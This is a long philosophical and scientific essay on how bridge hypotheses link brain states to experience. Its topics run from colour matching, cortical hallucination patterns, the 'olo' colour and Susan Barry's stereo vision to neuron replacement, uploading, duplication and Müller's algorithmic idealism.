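With a good enough theory of hearing, Nora might learn something about life with a cochlear implant that she couldn't learn from her imagination or from other recipients. Scientists have come closest to such a theory for vision. They can sometimes predict whether two sights will look alike, what shapes a hallucination may take, or where a colour nobody has seen will lie among the familiar ones. These predictions rely on bridge hypotheses, which scientists were testing long before Bensinger wrote about them.

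### Lights that must look the same

The British physiologist Giles Brindley proposed the best known of these in *Physiology of the Retina and Visual Pathway* (1960) and called it a linking hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if two stimuli send indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person cannot tell the sensations apart. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, describe it as a usable version of an older idea, that different perceptions require different brain states. Nobody can yet tell when two whole brain states are identical, but scientists can compare what two lights do to the eye.

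The eye has three types of cone, the cells that detect colour in daylight. L, M and S cones respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. A cone's response depends on how much light it absorbs, whatever the wavelength, so two lights must look the same if each type of cone absorbs equal amounts of both. Take some invented numbers for lights that S cones barely absorb:

| Light | Absorbed by L cones | Absorbed by M cones |
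|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 70 | 50 |
| One unit of red | 40 | 10 |
| One unit of green | 15 | 20 |
| One unit of red and two of green | 70 | 50 |

Someone who has seen the yellow light but never the mixture can predict that the mixture will look exactly like it. She needs no theory of how the brain produces yellow. Colour screens rely on this match to show yellow without emitting any yellow light.

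The same reasoning applies to light that people normally can't see. If two infrared photons reach a cone's pigment at almost the same moment, the pigment can absorb them together, as if they were one photon with half the wavelength. Infrared light of 1,064 nanometres should therefore look at least partly like green light of 532 nanometres. In a University of California, Berkeley dissertation, *Decoupling Retinal Input from its Physiological Constraints*, Doyle (2026) had people match this infrared light by adjusting a mixture of 532-nanometre green and 680-nanometre red until the two looked the same. The mixture presumably included red because cones also absorb a few single infrared photons. Sharper focus makes two photons more likely to arrive together, and when Doyle corrected for the blur of each person's eye, the effect became 8.5 to 36.8 times brighter at the highest power.

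Brindley's hypothesis doesn't work in reverse. As Morgan and colleagues point out, people can lose colour vision through damage to the brain, and two lights may then look the same to them even though their cones absorb very different amounts. The American vision scientist Davida Teller put such relations in order in *Linking Propositions* (1984). She described several families of principles that link physiological states to perceptual ones, and stated each in four logical forms. For the family that includes Brindley's hypothesis, they are:

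| Form | Claim |
|---|---|
| Identity | The same physiological state gives the same experience |
| Contrapositive of identity | Different experiences require different physiological states |
| Converse of identity | The same experience requires the same physiological state |
| Contrapositive of the converse | Different physiological states give different experiences |

Identity and its converse are each logically equivalent to their own contrapositives, but identity doesn't imply the converse. A forecaster can use identity to show that an untried stimulus will look like a familiar one. But the converse doesn't follow, so if the stimulus sends her brain a signal it has never received before, she can't use identity alone to predict whether she will notice any difference, let alone what the difference will be like.

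Brindley also distinguished two sorts of evidence. Class A observations establish whether a person can tell two stimuli apart, and Class B observations include everything else, such as what colour something looks. Morgan and colleagues mention the rule of thumb that one could train a pigeon to do a Class A task. The physicist W. S. Stiles trusted only Class A observations and declined to discuss whether blue and green are sharply different sensations.

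This caution is warranted because a change in how something looks can be hard to distinguish from a change in how people answer. Morgan and colleagues showed people three blobs in a row and asked whether the middle one lay above or below the line through the other two. When people answered "up" whenever they were unsure, their results shifted as if the blob had looked higher, and their precision stayed the same.

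Despite this problem, researchers are trying to test more ambitious links between physiology and experience. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a planned comparison between theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory ties the character of an experience to the causal structure of the physical system that has it. The theory suggests that if the region around the blind spot has less visual cortex, it should seem to contain less space. A rival theory, in which the brain infers what lies in the gap, allows for full or partial correction of this distortion. Participants will compare distances, areas and curved paths near the blind spot and elsewhere. Even if the result is clear, researchers would have to rule out a change in how people answer rather than in what they experience.

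### Why stripes on the cortex look like rings, rays or spirals

People who take hallucinogens or stare at flickering lights often see geometric patterns. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver, who began studying mescaline in the 1920s, sorted these patterns into four groups: tunnels and funnels, spirals, lattices such as honeycombs and chequerboards, and cobwebs. In *Geometric Visual Hallucinations, Euclidean Symmetry and the Functional Architecture of Striate Cortex* (2001), Paul Bressloff, Jack Cowan and colleagues traced all four to the wiring of the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals to the cortex.

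Neighbouring points in the visual field correspond to neighbouring points on V1, but the centre of gaze takes up far more room than the edges. At $r$ degrees from the centre, one degree of the visual field takes up roughly $k/r$ millimetres of cortex. (The formula needs a correction near the centre, where it would otherwise become infinite.) For people, $k$ is about 17, according to estimates that Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt published in 1991. One degree therefore takes up 1.7 millimetres at 10 degrees from the centre and 0.85 at 20 degrees. Adding up these lengths from a reference distance $r_0$ gives the position on the cortex:

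$$x = k\ln\frac{r}{r_0}.$$

Going from 5 to 10 degrees takes $17\ln 2$, or about 12 millimetres of cortex, and so does going from 10 to 20.

Now go around the centre instead of away from it. An arc through an angle $\theta$, in radians, has a length of $r\theta$ degrees. At $k/r$ millimetres per degree, it takes up

$$y = r\theta\cdot\frac{k}{r} = k\theta$$

millimetres. A quarter turn therefore takes up the same length of cortex at any distance from the centre.

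Suppose a straight stripe of active cells runs across V1 along the line $ax+by=c$. Substituting for $x$ and $y$ gives the curve in the visual field that corresponds to it:

$$r = C\,e^{-(b/a)\theta},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The direction of the stripe determines the shape.

- If $b=0$, then $r$ is constant and the stripe corresponds to a circle around the centre of gaze. Stripes that repeat every 4 millimetres correspond to rings that each have a radius $e^{4/17}$ times that of the ring inside, or about 27% larger, like the walls of a tunnel.
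- If $a=0$, the first equation leaves only $\theta$ fixed, so the stripe corresponds to a ray. Stripes 4 millimetres apart correspond to rays about 13 degrees apart.
- If neither is zero, the stripe corresponds to a spiral. With $a=b$, its distance from the centre changes by a factor of $e^{\pi/2}$, or 4.8, with each quarter turn.

(Each half of the brain covers half of the visual field, so a whole ring needs matching stripes on both sides.)

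This calculation concerns only anatomy. To predict what the person sees, we must also assume that a given pattern of activity on V1 looks the same whatever caused it. A real set of rings would produce parallel stripes on V1, so a drug that produces such stripes should make the person see rings. This assumption is Brindley's hypothesis applied to the cortex, where it is less secure than when applied to signals from the eye. Teller and Edward Pugh used the term "bridge locus" for the neurons whose activity directly underlies perception. If those neurons lie beyond V1, a drug might also change the processing between V1 and them.

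The other task is to explain why V1 should produce stripes at all. Bard Ermentrout and Cowan worked out an answer in the late 1970s. *Standing and travelling waves in a spherical brain model* summarises it as a Turing instability, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who used the idea to explain how patterns form in living things. In the simplest case, nearby cells excite one another and cells slightly further apart inhibit one another. A faint ripple of activity then grows or fades at a rate proportional to

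$$-1+\mu W(q).$$

Here $q$ is how tightly the ripple repeats, $W(q)$ is how strongly the connections support a ripple with that spacing, and $\mu$ is how excitable the cortex is. The $-1$ represents the tendency of activity to die away.

Suppose that $W$ is 0.5 for ripples 4 millimetres apart, 0.3 for uniform activity, and below 0.5 for everything else. If $\mu$ is 1.5, the 4-millimetre ripples fade at a rate of $-0.25$, and everything else fades faster. If a drug raises $\mu$ to 2.1, these ripples grow at $+0.05$, while uniform activity still fades at $-0.37$. The cortex then forms a pattern even when the light has none. One set of ripples makes stripes, two at right angles make squares, and three at 60 degrees to one another make hexagons.

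In this early model, each point on the cortex was only more or less active, so the patterns consisted of lighter and darker patches. But many V1 cells respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, called their preferred angle. Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues added this to the model by giving each place on V1 cells for every angle. Cells far apart connect if their preferred angles are similar and the line between them runs in that direction. Rotating the cortex therefore leaves the wiring unchanged only if every cell's preferred angle rotates with it. The possible patterns now include lattices of short line segments.

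| Pattern on V1 | What it corresponds to in the visual field | Klüver's group |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Rings, rays or spirals | Tunnels and funnels; spirals |
| Squares or hexagons | Chequered patterns that grow larger towards the edge | Lattices |
| Lattices of line segments | Outlined honeycombs and webs | Lattices; cobwebs |

The model therefore reproduces examples from all four groups. Klüver had described these groups decades earlier, so the model explains what people had already reported rather than predicting it. It also does little to predict which pattern a person will see on a given occasion. If the cortex is wired the same way in every direction, stripes in one direction are as likely as stripes in another, so rings are no more likely than spirals.

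The cortex may also be less uniform than the model assumes. Veltz, Chossat and Faugeras (2015), in *On the Effects on Cortical Spontaneous Activity of the Symmetries*, note that V1 has pinwheels, points around which the preferred angle rotates, which repeat at about the same spacing as the Turing patterns. The pinwheels might therefore determine where a pattern settles. The review *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations* lists the V1 model among four prominent explanations for hallucinations caused by flicker and calls the mechanism debated. Other explanations involve the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, or brain rhythms that synchronise with the light.

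Still, someone about to take a hallucinogen for the first time could draw some of what he might see, even if no user had ever described it to him. He has seen rings and spirals before, so he only needs to learn from the theory that the drug can produce a familiar pattern of brain activity.

### Stimulating only the M cones

No such help is available for a signal that the brain has never received. Any natural light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L cones, S cones or both, because those two types together respond to every wavelength that M cones do. Around 2016, Ren Ng, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began to wonder what people would see if something stimulated only their M cones.

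In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) used a system called Oz to stimulate individual cones. They first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each person's retina and identified each cone's type. During the experiment, an infrared beam tracked the eye's movements while a second laser delivered 100,000 tiny doses of visible light per second, each aimed at a chosen cone. The person looked at a fixed point and saw a coloured square, less than a degree across, a little to one side.

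They described each colour by the relative activity of the three types of cone,

$$(l,m,s)=\frac{(L,M,S)}{L+M+S}.$$

Pure M stimulation would be $(0,1,0)$, which no natural light can produce. James Fong, a doctoral student, named the colour "olo" because he thought the digits looked like that word.

In practice, much of the light misses. Fong and colleagues estimated that the target cone absorbed one-third of the light that cones caught and its neighbours two-thirds. A rough version of their model shows how far this moves the colour. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the light leaks evenly over all the cones, and M cones make up a fraction $p$ of them. If the lasers aim only at M cones, the average light per cone is proportional to

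$$L: f, \qquad M: f+\frac{1-f}{p}.$$

With $f=2/3$ and $p=0.32$, as in one of the subjects, these come to 0.67 and 1.71. If L and M cones are equally sensitive to the green laser and S cones don't respond to it, $m$ is $1.71/2.38$, or 72%. It would be 100% with perfect aim and 50% with no aim.

Fong and colleagues obtained the two-thirds figure by fitting their model to the colours people reported, so they did not predict it. Other consequences of the theory don't depend on that figure. If all the doses missed their targets, the square should have the laser's ordinary colour. With a 543-nanometre laser, which barely affects S cones, changing which cones the laser targets should move the colour along a line. With a 488-nanometre laser, which affects all three types, the possible colours should fill a triangle. The results matched all three predictions.

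Five people made 222 colour matches. Three were co-authors, including Ng and Austin Roorda, the vision scientist whose laboratory had developed the targeting method. These three knew the study's purpose but not which condition they were seeing. The other two worked in a participating laboratory and did not know the purpose.

In each trial, the Oz square and an adjustable square appeared in turn at the same spot, for one second each with a second of darkness in between. The subjects turned dials until the two looked the same. For olo, the adjustable square could show nearly pure light of a single wavelength, the most saturated light there is. The best matches were between 501 and 512 nanometres, in the teal range, but every subject had to add white light to the olo square before the two matched.

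This shows that olo lies outside the normal range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teal light produces an $(L,M,S)$ response of $(30,45,8)$, and that the person has added white light worth $(6,6,6)$ to olo. Then olo itself is worth

$$(30,45,8)-(6,6,6)=(24,39,2),$$

and M's share rises from 54% for the teal light to 60% for olo. Since the teal light is already at the edge of what natural light can do, olo must be beyond it.

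As a control, Fong and colleagues randomly mixed in trials in which each dose landed about two cones away from its target. The laser and the pattern of doses were otherwise the same, but subjects saw roughly the laser's own colour. Subjects also did two tasks with right answers, judging the angle of a red line on an olo background and the direction in which a red dot was circling. They did well when the doses were on target but could only guess when the doses missed.

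Three of the five subjects were co-authors. This matters little for those two tasks, which a pigeon could in principle do, but it matters more for the matches, because subjects chose when to stop adjusting. The square was also often uneven, and Fong and colleagues told subjects to match whatever part looked least like the laser, so the matches describe the best examples of olo rather than the square's average appearance.

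### What nobody knew about olo beforehand

Ng could not have predicted from Brindley's hypothesis alone that olo would look new, because a new signal doesn't necessarily produce a new colour. He also had to assume that the brain would preserve the difference between this signal and familiar ones, which earlier experiments gave some reason to doubt. According to *It's not easy seeing green*, spots of light small enough to hit a single cone look very different in colour depending on where they land on the retina.

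Theory predicted olo's position relative to other colours, which the matches confirmed, but not how olo would look. My Modern Met's *What is Olo?* quotes Ng as saying that the team expected an unprecedented colour signal, "but we didn't know what the brain would do with it." In Science Friday's *A Precisely Pointed Laser Allows People To See New Color ‘Olo’* (2025), Fong recalls that the team might at first have called it the greenest green anyone had ever seen, and that this would have been wrong. An early proposal for the project was titled "The Grass Is Greenest in Oz Vision", according to TVOvermind's *Scientists Have Found A Way To Show Humans A New Color*.

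The subjects called olo teal, green, blue-greenish, or "green, a little blue". They all rated its saturation 4 out of 4, while their ratings for single-wavelength light of a similar hue averaged 2.9. These are Class B observations, and a person who has spent years trying to make a new colour may rate it generously. Olo matched a teal light only after subjects had diluted olo with white light. Adding white light can change a colour's hue, so the matches don't settle what hue olo has.

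Some scientists deny that olo is a new colour. John Barbur, a vision scientist at City St George's, University of London, considers it a highly saturated green, according to *Fact Check*. Manuel Spitschan, who was not involved in the work, called the method "a truly groundbreaking advance" in Scientific American's *Researchers Discover New Color That’s Impossible to See without Lasering Your Retinas*. Much of the dispute is about the word "new". Olo is new in the sense that no ordinary light can match it, and the white-light result is strong evidence for this. It doesn't seem to be a new hue, as red would be to someone who had only seen blue and yellow, and Ng doesn't claim that it is. He told Science Friday that he could name it immediately.

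A person who has never seen olo can therefore form some idea of it by picturing a vivid teal and trying to make it more vivid. She knows to start from teal only because of the five subjects' reports, and might have started from the green of grass if she had only the theory and her own imagination.

Ng's group also wants to show people colours for which there is no familiar starting point. They plan to treat some of the cones in a colour-blind person's eye as if they belonged to the missing type, and some of the cones of a person with ordinary vision as if they belonged to a fourth type. It isn't clear whether the brain could use such a signal. The best evidence comes from squirrel monkeys. After gene therapy gave them a third type of cone, they passed colour tests they had always failed. A colour-blind man might infer from this that he too could learn to distinguish red from green, but he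 couldn't infer how red would look to him.

*Oz Vision* (Roorda, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the display could cover more than 5,000 cones. The display can also imitate disease by withholding light from some of a healthy person's cones. In her dissertation, Doyle did this to four people and measured the smallest ring in which they could locate a gap. Small eye movements carried the cones that still received light over different parts of the ring, so people could gradually fill in the rest. Eye movements did not help when she instead removed the same share of dots from the picture.

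In another of Doyle's experiments, subjects reported that a patch with missing cones came to look uniform within 20 seconds, unless the loss was as high as 85%. People who imagine losing most of their cones probably picture a world full of holes instead. Someone who expects to lose cones to a disease could learn from trying this, much as a reversible trial of an implant would help the patient with chronic pain. But the trial would cover only a patch about twice as wide as the full moon, and it would not show her what years of disease do to the rest of the visual system.

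### Susan Barry's first sight of depth

Susan Barry, a neurobiologist at Mount Holyoke College, gained a new experience of depth, much as Ng hopes to give colour-blind people a new experience of colour. She had been cross-eyed since infancy. Three childhood operations made her eyes look straight, but her eyes still pointed at slightly different places, so her brain could not combine their images into stereoscopic vision. She learned this in a college class about cross-eyed cats.

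Savoie's *Susan Barry* recounts that the neurologist Oliver Sacks asked Barry at a party whether she could imagine seeing in stereo, and she answered without much thought that of course she could. At 48, she did exercises with an optometrist to train her eyes to aim at the same point. One day her car's steering wheel seemed to float in front of the dashboard, with a volume of space behind it. According to the Mount Holyoke Alumnae Association's *A Closer Look*, she first attributed this to the fading daylight. As the experiences continued, she realised that she had not been able to imagine stereoscopic depth, and wrote to Sacks to correct her answer. The Marginalian's *The Art of Allowing Change* (2024) likens her to Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room.

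Barry could have predicted a good deal about her new vision from physiology. The images in the two eyes differ because the eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart. For two objects at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ metres, the difference in angle is roughly

$$0.065\left(\frac{1}{d_1}-\frac{1}{d_2}\right)$$

radians. For branches 2 and 2.1 metres away, this comes to about 5 minutes of arc. People with good stereoscopic vision can detect differences of less than one, so she could have predicted that she would see which branch was nearer without moving her head. That is a Class A prediction, like the prediction that olo would need white light to match teal. It contains nothing about the "pockets of space" between branches that she described in an interview with Lehrer, in *From 2-D to 3-D Sight*.

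Barry is a counterexample to the belief that nobody can gain stereoscopic vision after early childhood, provided her diagnosis was right. She also knew the science of stereoscopic vision and felt sure that she could imagine it, but later concluded that she had been wrong. Even an expert's confidence that she can imagine an experience therefore doesn't guarantee that she imagines it accurately.

We can't tell from her case how often this happens. She became well known partly because she was surprised, and someone whose new vision looked as expected would have had less reason to write to Sacks. We also have no record of what she imagined before the change. She compared her new vision with her memory of a quick answer at a party, and she might have done better if she had tried harder, perhaps by building on other experiences as Amy Kind suggests. Researchers could test this by asking patients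 to describe what they expect before they begin the exercises. Those who gain stereoscopic vision could then judge how accurate their descriptions were.

Reasoning from others had misled Barry too. Scientists had inferred from cats that people like her could never gain stereoscopic vision. People who already had it were also poor guides to what she would feel, because many told her that the world looks about the same with one eye closed. They had never lived without it, and Barry thinks that their brains fill in the missing depth from a lifetime of seeing with two eyes. She would have learnt more from others who had gained stereoscopic vision as adults, and her book, *Fixing My Gaze*, describes several.

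## Replaced neurons, uploads and copies: when similarity itself is in doubt

When Susan Barry wrote to Oliver Sacks about her new vision, he might have wondered how well she had described it, but he had no reason to doubt that she saw something. Suppose Helen has a disease that is slowly killing her neurons, and a surgeon offers to replace them with silicon chips. Each chip will receive the signals its neuron used to receive and send the signals the neuron would have sent. The hundred people who have already had the operation all say that nothing has changed and that music still moves them.

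These surrogates are about as good as Helen could hope for, except that they would say the same thing even if they no longer felt anything. People speak by moving muscles in response to nerve signals, and the chips send the same signals as the neurons did. Philosophers call such a system a functional duplicate, because its parts affect one another and the outside world just as the original's parts did.

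Helen is unsure about two bridge hypotheses. On the functional one, experiences go with what brain cells do, whatever the material. On the biological one, they go with living tissue that does those things. Both fit every state that Helen's brain has been in so far. The drug users' reports could correct Rob's bridge because everyone took it for granted that the users' words reflected their experiences, but the biological hypothesis denies this for people with chips. Call the hypotheses $F$ and $B$, and call the hundred reports $R$. Then

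$$\frac{P(F\mid R)}{P(B\mid R)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(R\mid F)}{P(R\mid B)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(B)}.$$

The last step holds because both hypotheses predict the same signals, and the signals determine the reports. If Helen starts with even odds, her odds will still be even after a million reports.

She also can't settle first whether the patients are similar to her. They are as much like her as her neighbours are if $F$ is true, but differ from her in the one respect that matters if $B$ is true. She would therefore need to know which bridge is right before she could use the patients to find out. She can confidently predict only that she too would say nothing had changed.

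Uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, raises the same doubt. Markus Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, remarks that neither observing a simulated mind nor questioning it would settle whether it has an inner life, as we do.

### Fading and dancing qualia

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that the chips would preserve Helen's experience. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) His argument rests on what would happen to people during the replacement, not on what they say afterwards.

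Suppose that a brain made entirely of chips has no experience. Helen has experiences now, so they must disappear at some point in the operation. They might all vanish when the surgeon replaces one neuron, but then a single cell among billions would make the difference between a rich inner life and none. If they don't vanish all at once, they fade gradually. Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, halfway through the operation, at a basketball game. Joe says that he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, because his brain still works as it always did, but he experiences only pale pinks, or something duller still. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it very unlikely, and concludes that Joe's experience doesn't fade.

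John Searle had told the story differently in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one of his versions, the patient notices that he is going blind and wants to shout it, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the wish to shout would be a new thought, and the chips don't change how the patient's brain functions in any way that could produce one. This seems right if thoughts depend on function.

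A defender of the biological hypothesis does better to accept that Joe is mistaken. People can be badly wrong about what they see. Some people who go blind through brain damage insist that they can still see, a condition called Anton's syndrome. But they bump into furniture, and doctors can find what has gone wrong with their judgement, whereas Joe passes every test. Schwitzgebel's subjects were healthy and careful, and they wrongly thought that a square foot of desk looked sharp all at once, but their mistake was much smaller than Joe's.

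Chalmers assumes that a rational person can't be so wrong about their own experience. That is plausible for people with living brains, the only people anyone has been able to study. Applying it to Joe means generalising from one kind of case, which is what Mill's critics accused him of doing. Joe would also make the same judgement whether or not the biological hypothesis is true, since his judgement depends only on signals. His mistake looks strange, but we should expect it if the biological hypothesis is true.

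The second argument concerns chips that preserve experience but alter its character. Suppose that with a brain full of chips Helen would see blue where she now sees red, and that the chips are installed in ten equal stages. Chalmers argues that ten differences too small to notice can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one stage must change her experience by a noticeable amount. Suppose the surgeon installs the chips for that stage beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch that selects which set is in use. Each time he flips the switch, the colour Helen sees when she looks at an apple changes. But her brain works the same way in both positions, so she can't say, or even think, that anything has happened. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that she could miss these changes in her experience.

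People do miss large changes. In an experiment that Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions. During the conversation, two people carrying a door walked between the stranger and the pedestrian, and another man took the stranger's place behind it. About half the pedestrians didn't notice. But they had no reason to study the stranger's face, whereas Helen could be staring at the apple and waiting for a change.

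A more serious objection is that she has to compare the present colour with her memory of the last one to notice a change. After the switch, the signals that carry the memory match the signals from the apple, as they would have if nothing had happened. Her failure to notice therefore follows from the design of the chips. Anyone who finds this failure absurd is again assuming that attentive people notice what happens to their experience, which a defender of the biological hypothesis denies in Joe's case.

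The alternatives are odd, so both arguments still give Helen some reason to favour the functional hypothesis, but no more than that. They also require chips that copy everything relevant about a neuron, and the philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that anything very unlike a neuron could. As she points out in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. Neurons respond to chemicals that drift through the tissue, and they change shape as they learn. A real chip would duplicate only some of this, so even if $F$ is true, Helen would need to know whether it leaves out something that matters.

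### Testing the chips on oneself

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, proposes a "chip test" in *Artificial You* (2019) to find out whether chips can support consciousness. Surgeons replace a part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip while the subject stays awake and reports any change. If the subject loses part of her visual field, the surgeons try another chip. If no chip of that kind ever works, we have reason to think that such chips can't support consciousness, but if one does, they might.

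In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness: Promising but Flawed* (2021), David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". It is meant for people who suspect that a chip could process information and drive speech without any experience. After the operation, the subject says she can still see the whole room. But the chip now supplies the signals that lead her to say this, so people with that suspicion have as much reason to doubt her report as to doubt the chip. Anyone who trusts the report probably didn't have the suspicion in the first place.

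Exact duplicates make the difficulty worse. If the chip sends exactly the right signals, the subject will report no change. If she reports a loss, her speech has changed, so the chip must have sent the wrong signals and the copy isn't exact.

Repeated failures could still be informative, because if engineers found nothing wrong with the signals they had designed the chips to copy, they would have to conclude that neurons do something they had overlooked. Udell and Schwitzgebel also think the test could be useful to theorists whose views about consciousness suit it, such as someone who doubts that chips have experiences but feels sure that the parts of the brain that introspect, if still biological, would notice a gap.

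Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, proposes a test that leaves more of the judge's brain intact. *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022) bases the test on patients whose surgeons have cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half then seems to have its own view of the opposite side of the world, while an intact brain combines the two views. Watanabe would connect one living hemisphere to a machine that takes the place of the other, using the same pathways as the natural fibres. If the subject saw both sides of the world as one scene, Watanabe would conclude that the machine is conscious.

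In the early visual areas, the natural fibres between the hemispheres mostly carry information about a strip of the visual field near the vertical midline. The living hemisphere therefore doesn't receive enough detail to build the missing half of the scene by itself. If the subject still sees that half in detail, the detail presumably belongs to the machine's experience.

But the subject speaks with her living hemisphere, which will say whatever the signals through the connection lead it to say. A machine that sent the same signals as a natural hemisphere would lead her to say the same words, whether or not the machine had any experience. A sceptic can also suppose that the signals are enough to make the living hemisphere *believe* that it sees the far side in detail.

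Helen's own verdict after the surgery will add nothing to the hundred reports, because she can already predict it. Her chips will go through the same steps and reach the same verdict whether $F$ or $B$ is true. If $F$ is true, she will also wake up with experiences, and she will arguably know that she has them in a way that no observer could. Having them might add something to the reports, but only for her, and it would come too late for her decision.

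### One person before, two people afterwards

So far Helen has one successor, and she doubts whether that successor feels anything. Copying raises a problem even if we grant that everyone involved has experiences. In *Algorithmic idealism*, slides for an August 2026 talk, Müller imagines that someone puts Freya to sleep and duplicates her. One Freya wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green room. This is science fiction for a human, but Müller notes that present technology could do it if Freya were an AI. What colour should Freya expect to see?

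We ordinarily predict what will happen to us by working out where we are in the world, using the laws of physics to predict how the world will change, and then looking at what happens at our place in it. McQueen and Müller (2026) point out in *Realism about the external world* that this works in daily life and has worked in every physics experiment so far. For Freya, it predicts one copy in a blue room and one in a green room. That description of the future is complete and correct, but it doesn't give a probability that she will see blue.

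Freya can't work out her chance of seeing blue from other people either. If 100 people have been through the duplication before her, then 100 copies woke up in blue rooms and 100 in green ones. Those totals would be the same whether each person's chance of seeing blue had been a half or nine in ten, or there was no such chance at all. This would be true even if the others were exactly like her, so the problem isn't a lack of similarity.

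Most people would say a half. The philosopher Adam Elga has defended a principle that supports this, which says that a person should give equal credence to similar situations that she might be in. It has strange results when the number of copies depends on chance. In an example that Müller developed with the physicist Caroline Jones, many laboratories each contain a sleeping Freya and a sleeping Wigner. Someone tosses a fair coin in each laboratory and, if it lands heads, makes a second copy of that Freya but not of Wigner. Everyone then wakes up. In 100 laboratories there will be about 50 heads, and therefore 100 Freyas who wake up after heads and 50 who wake up after tails:

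| | After heads | After tails | Credence in tails | Total result if all pay 66 cents for a ticket worth $1 after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freyas | 100 | 50 | 1/3 | Gain of $1 |
| Wigners | 50 | 50 | 1/2 | Loss of $16 |

Freya and Wigner can be in the same room and know the same facts about the same coin, yet under Elga's principle she should buy the ticket and he should refuse it. According to Müller, he and Jones have proved that the principle can't hold together with two others, one of which is that irrelevant information shouldn't change one's beliefs. So even the natural answer of a half depends on a principle that one can't simply add to the rest of probability theory.

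Müller's strongest example is a dialogue set in 2048. A terminally ill patient has paid a company to simulate her after her death, and she asks her doctor whether she will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs at her. He says that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that these are all the facts, so he asks what she is uncertain about. Müller sides with the patient. He argues that anyone can undergo such an experiment and that it will have a result, so it is implausible that nothing can be said about that result beforehand.

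Freya's case, however, has two outcomes. One copy sees blue and the other sees green, as physics predicted. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made duplication cases famous, thought that there need be no further fact about which copy is her. On his view, Freya can still plan sensibly by asking people who woke up in each room what it was like and providing for both of her successors. This would answer me-or-her questions about money and comfort, but it wouldn't tell a dying woman whether to expect to experience anything.

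### Müller's reversal

Müller (2024), in a paper also called *Algorithmic idealism*, asks first what one should expect to experience next, and only then what the world is like. Ordinary physics starts from the world and derives what observers see. Müller starts from an observer's "self state", which is their complete state at one moment, including memories and much that is unconscious, and postulates a law for what the next self state will be. He does not assume that a brain produces this state or that a world contains it.

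In the simplest version, which he worked out for *Law without law*, a self state is a string of bits that grows by one bit at a time. The chances for the next bit come from the weights $M$ of Solomonoff induction, the method by which AIXI predicts. For a present state $x$ and a next bit $b$,

$$P(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

AIXI would use these probabilities as its beliefs. For Müller, they are objective chances that hold whether or not the observer can calculate anything. Roughly, the easier it is to compress a possible future together with the present state, the more likely that future is to come next.

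Müller then recovers the physical world as a consequence. For any computable world with a rule for tracking one observer through it, let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the observer's chances in that world. Müller proves that, with a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, the observer's actual chances converge on these. The bound is tiny for any one world, but it is twice as large for a world whose program is one bit shorter. In the long run, observers can therefore expect to find themselves in what looks like a simple world with stable laws.

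In Müller's theory, another person's chances of having an experience depend on her own self state, so they could differ from your chances of seeing her have it. Suppose the laws of your world imply that you will almost certainly see your friend watch the sun rise tomorrow. We normally take for granted that she will then almost certainly see it rise, but in this theory that needs proof. Müller proves that the two predictions nearly agree if her self state is much more complex than the shortest program that predicts what you will see happen to her. He argues that ordinary people satisfy this condition, because each of them carries a huge record of a world with simple laws.

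This is the similarity assumption with a condition attached. McQueen and Müller mention certain computer simulations of people as cases where the condition may fail. If it does, the dying patient could watch a hundred uploaded people wake up and describe their new lives, and still be wrong to expect the same for herself. Müller says that a person should expect to wake up in some kinds of simulation but not in others.

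With copies, the theory again bases chances on descriptions, not on the number of bodies. If Freya's two futures are about equally compressible, each has a chance of about a half. If the engineers put a thousand identical Freyas in identical green rooms, all of them share one self state, and the theory does not multiply that state's chance by a thousand. Müller applies the same reasoning to cosmology. Some theories of the universe imply that brains assembled briefly by random fluctuations, known as Boltzmann brains, vastly outnumber ordinary ones. He holds that we should still expect an ordinary next moment, because the chaos around a Boltzmann brain would be almost incompressible given the brain's present state.

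### What the reversal costs

Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher at Chapman University, co-wrote the 2026 paper with Müller but opposes the theory. He asks what the theory's chances are chances of. Suppose surgeons divide a patient's brain and each half lives on in its own body. The theory gives each successor a chance of about a half. If a self moves from one state to another, it ends up in one body, and the other body apparently has no self in it. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them, and McQueen thinks only a physical world could do this.

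Müller answers that the theory needs no selves. Physicists use the probabilities of quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what they mean. He describes Alice, who is duplicated repeatedly, with the two copies seeing different things each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 conscious people who all remember being Alice, and no outside observer could ever find out which of them she "became".

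That makes the chances very hard to test. Suppose in each round one copy sees a 0 and the other sees a 1, and the theory gives each outcome a chance of a half. Of the 1,024 people after ten rounds, 672 will have seen between four and six 1s and may feel that the theory has passed. One will have seen ten 1s and will probably reject it. These numbers are certain in advance and would be the same if the chance of seeing a 1 were nine in ten. Müller replies that every probabilistic theory misleads a few unlucky people, as a lottery misleads its winner. But a lottery's organisers can check the odds from outside by counting tickets, and nobody can do this for Alice.

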